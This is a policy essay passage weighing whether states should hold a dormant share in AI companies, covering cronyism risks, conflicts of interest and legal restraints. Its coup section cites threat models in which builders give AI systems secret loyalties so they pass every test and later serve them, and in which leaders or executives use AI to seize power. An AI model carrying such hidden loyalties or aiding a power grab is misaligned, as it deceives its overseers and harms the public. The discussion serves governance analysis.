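R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that government ownership of technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism. R Street gives three main examples:

- Germany kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after privatizing it in 1996. The company lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network, and German broadband fell behind Scandinavia's.
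- When production of the Airbus A380 ran more than two years late in 2006, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country would lose jobs. The chief executive called political interference "a poison".
- In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20%. This let it defeat a proposal to keep one vote per share, which would have denied the state the double votes that a new law gave to long-term shareholders.

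The first two cases are weak evidence about a dormant state share, because in both, governments had large economic interests and a permanent say. Private telephone companies have also protected old networks, and R Street itself calls the Airbus record mixed, because the company did break Boeing's hold on the market. The Renault case is more relevant because France changed the voting rules by law, then bought more shares when it needed them to win. A state that held a narrow right over an AI company could likewise try to widen it, so the agreement would have to bar the state from voting any other shares.

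R Street also points out that AI differs from aircraft and telephone lines because people use its answers to form their beliefs. A government that could pressure a developer might influence its models' answers about the government. Even a dormant share carries some of this risk, because a company that fears the trigger may try to please the officials who decide whether it has occurred.

Other critics worry that a government will regulate a company less strictly if the government shares in its profits. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that a public fund would support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do, since doubling Nvidia's $5 trillion value would also double the value of the fund's Nvidia stake. Kalash warns that AI companies might offer the state a small stake as political insurance against antitrust cases and safety rules.

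Something similar may already have happened at Intel. After the government became a shareholder, Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. Patterson and Mallaby discuss the New York Times account of these calls in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast.

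A share with no claim on profits removes the state's financial motive but not its political ones, as Granite City showed. Whatever the share was worth, the state would also have a conflict of interest after the trigger. If the commerce secretary had appointed the director in charge of an AI company, the Commerce Department's testers would be judging the decisions of the secretary's appointee. Kalash would hold any state stake in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI.

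### Too much power for one leader

A more serious danger is that a president or prime minister could use a captured AI company against the country's own institutions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the observation that a leader who wants to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders or can warn the public. Advanced AI could weaken this protection in three ways:

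- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader alone.
- The people who build a system could give it secret loyalties, so that it passed every test and later acted for them.
- A small group could keep the best systems for itself and gain an overwhelming advantage in planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

A dormant state share could help with all three. A director with a majority of the board's votes could dismiss staff who objected, order the others to retrain a model, and restrict access to it. The charter would provide the authority, so the leader would not need to break into the company. The leader would still have to declare that the trigger had occurred, but someone planning a coup would be willing to declare it falsely.

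This danger remains if control stays in private hands. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers use their privileged access to an unreleased model to gather power. Davidson and colleagues also include the heads of AI companies among those who might attempt a coup. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the public elects none of the people who could stop such an executive.

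The two dangers are not equal, though. A head of government who gained control of a powerful model would also have an army, a police force and a public used to obeying the government, all of which a company executive with the same model would lack. Voters and courts can restrain a government in ways they can't restrain a company, but a coup is an attempt to escape those restraints. The objection is therefore very strong against a share that lets the state use or retrain models, and much weaker against one that only lets the state stop them.

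Supporters of a dormant share can also reply that governments will intervene anyway. Kalash asks whether public participation in AI companies will come about "deliberately and democratically or through crisis, coercion, and backroom deals". The two disputes over Anthropic in 2026 make the second possibility easy to imagine. But a share with weak limits would only add to the powers officials already have.

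### Restraints and what they cost in speed

| Restraint | Delay before the state can act | Abuse it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two determiners who must agree | Hours if both are ready, otherwise days | A false declaration by one official | One leader may control both |
| Court approval | About a day for a temporary order, a week for a hearing | Use without evidence | Judges may defer on national security |
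| Fixed end date | None | Permanent control | The state may keep a copy of the model |
| Power only to halt or secure models | None | Use of the models by officials | Halting a company to punish it |
| Independent trustee as holder | Hours if already in office, days if not | Direct orders from politicians | The trustee may hesitate or go too far |

To restrain abuse, the rule must require two authorities to agree before the state takes control, and let either one end it. In the Dutch case, the minister and the court could each keep the owner out. The minister, Vincent Karremans, said his freeze was separate from the court's decision, while Wingtech called the two coordinated (Caixin). Karremans suspended the freeze in November 2025 after talks with China, but Wingtech did not get its company back because the court's measures stayed in force.

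The two approvers must also be independent of each other. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model for the loss of civilian control over AI, argues more generally that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can disable every route to recovery. If the commerce secretary and the head of a testing agency must both approve a takeover, a president who can dismiss both doesn't have to persuade anyone. If the second approval comes from a court, or from a panel that the opposition in Congress helps to choose, the president needs help from outside the administration.

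Preparation can keep the delay short. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House. CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Determiners who already had security clearances, access to the company's reports and a deputy on call could probably decide within a day.

**Court approval.** The Enterprise Chamber took less than a day to issue temporary measures against Nexperia's management, and held a hearing five days later. This suggests that a judge could approve a takeover in advance without much delay. However, Nexperia's own executives brought that case and knew what had gone on inside the company. A government with only outside evidence might need longer to convince a judge.

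Courts take much longer to resolve a dispute than to intervene in it. The Enterprise Chamber did not order a full investigation until 11 February 2026, four months after its earlier ruling, and Nexperia (2026) expected the investigation to take several more months. According to the court's notice on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, it kept the administrator in place in the meantime because it thought the company needed calm.

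**A fixed end date** would restrain the state, because temporary control easily becomes long-lasting when nobody has set a limit, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show. The US government did leave some companies fairly quickly after the 2008 crisis. Patterson and Mallaby note that it sold its last shares in AIG in about 2012 and in General Motors in about 2013. But the crisis had clearly ended by then, and the government could raise money by selling the shares. Officials in charge of a dangerous AI model might never feel sure that the danger was over.

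An end date on the state's control would not slow its initial response. It may later help the company, because managers could obstruct the state's director for six months and then resume their plans. An end date also protects the owners' votes better than it protects the model, since the state could give back every board seat but keep a copy of the weights, and the company would have no reliable way to find out. Requiring the weights to stay on the company's own secured systems, and having an outside auditor check the access records, would reduce that risk.

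**Limiting the state to halting or securing models** is the one restraint that might let the state act faster, because stopping a model takes so few people. It also addresses most of the worry about coups, since officials could not train or use a model themselves. One determiner could order a week-long halt while the other and a court considered stronger measures.

Under this limit, the state could not remove managers who had hidden an accident or direct researchers to repair the model. A government could also use a halt to harm a company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that its business will lose to rivals if it fails to automate its own AI research. Halting one developer for six months while its competitors carried on could do it lasting damage, so even this narrow power needs a court's approval for any halt longer than a few days.

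**An independent trustee.** A trustee who holds the share can refuse an instruction that falls outside its terms. To act in an emergency, the trustee would have to be in office before the trigger, with security clearance and a state director ready to appoint. But trustees who answer to nobody can expand their task. In November 2026 the court-appointed officials at Nexperia were preparing to ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake in the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says they also proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but the officials deny planning to divide the company. The terms of a dormant state share should therefore bar the trustee from selling or breaking up the business.
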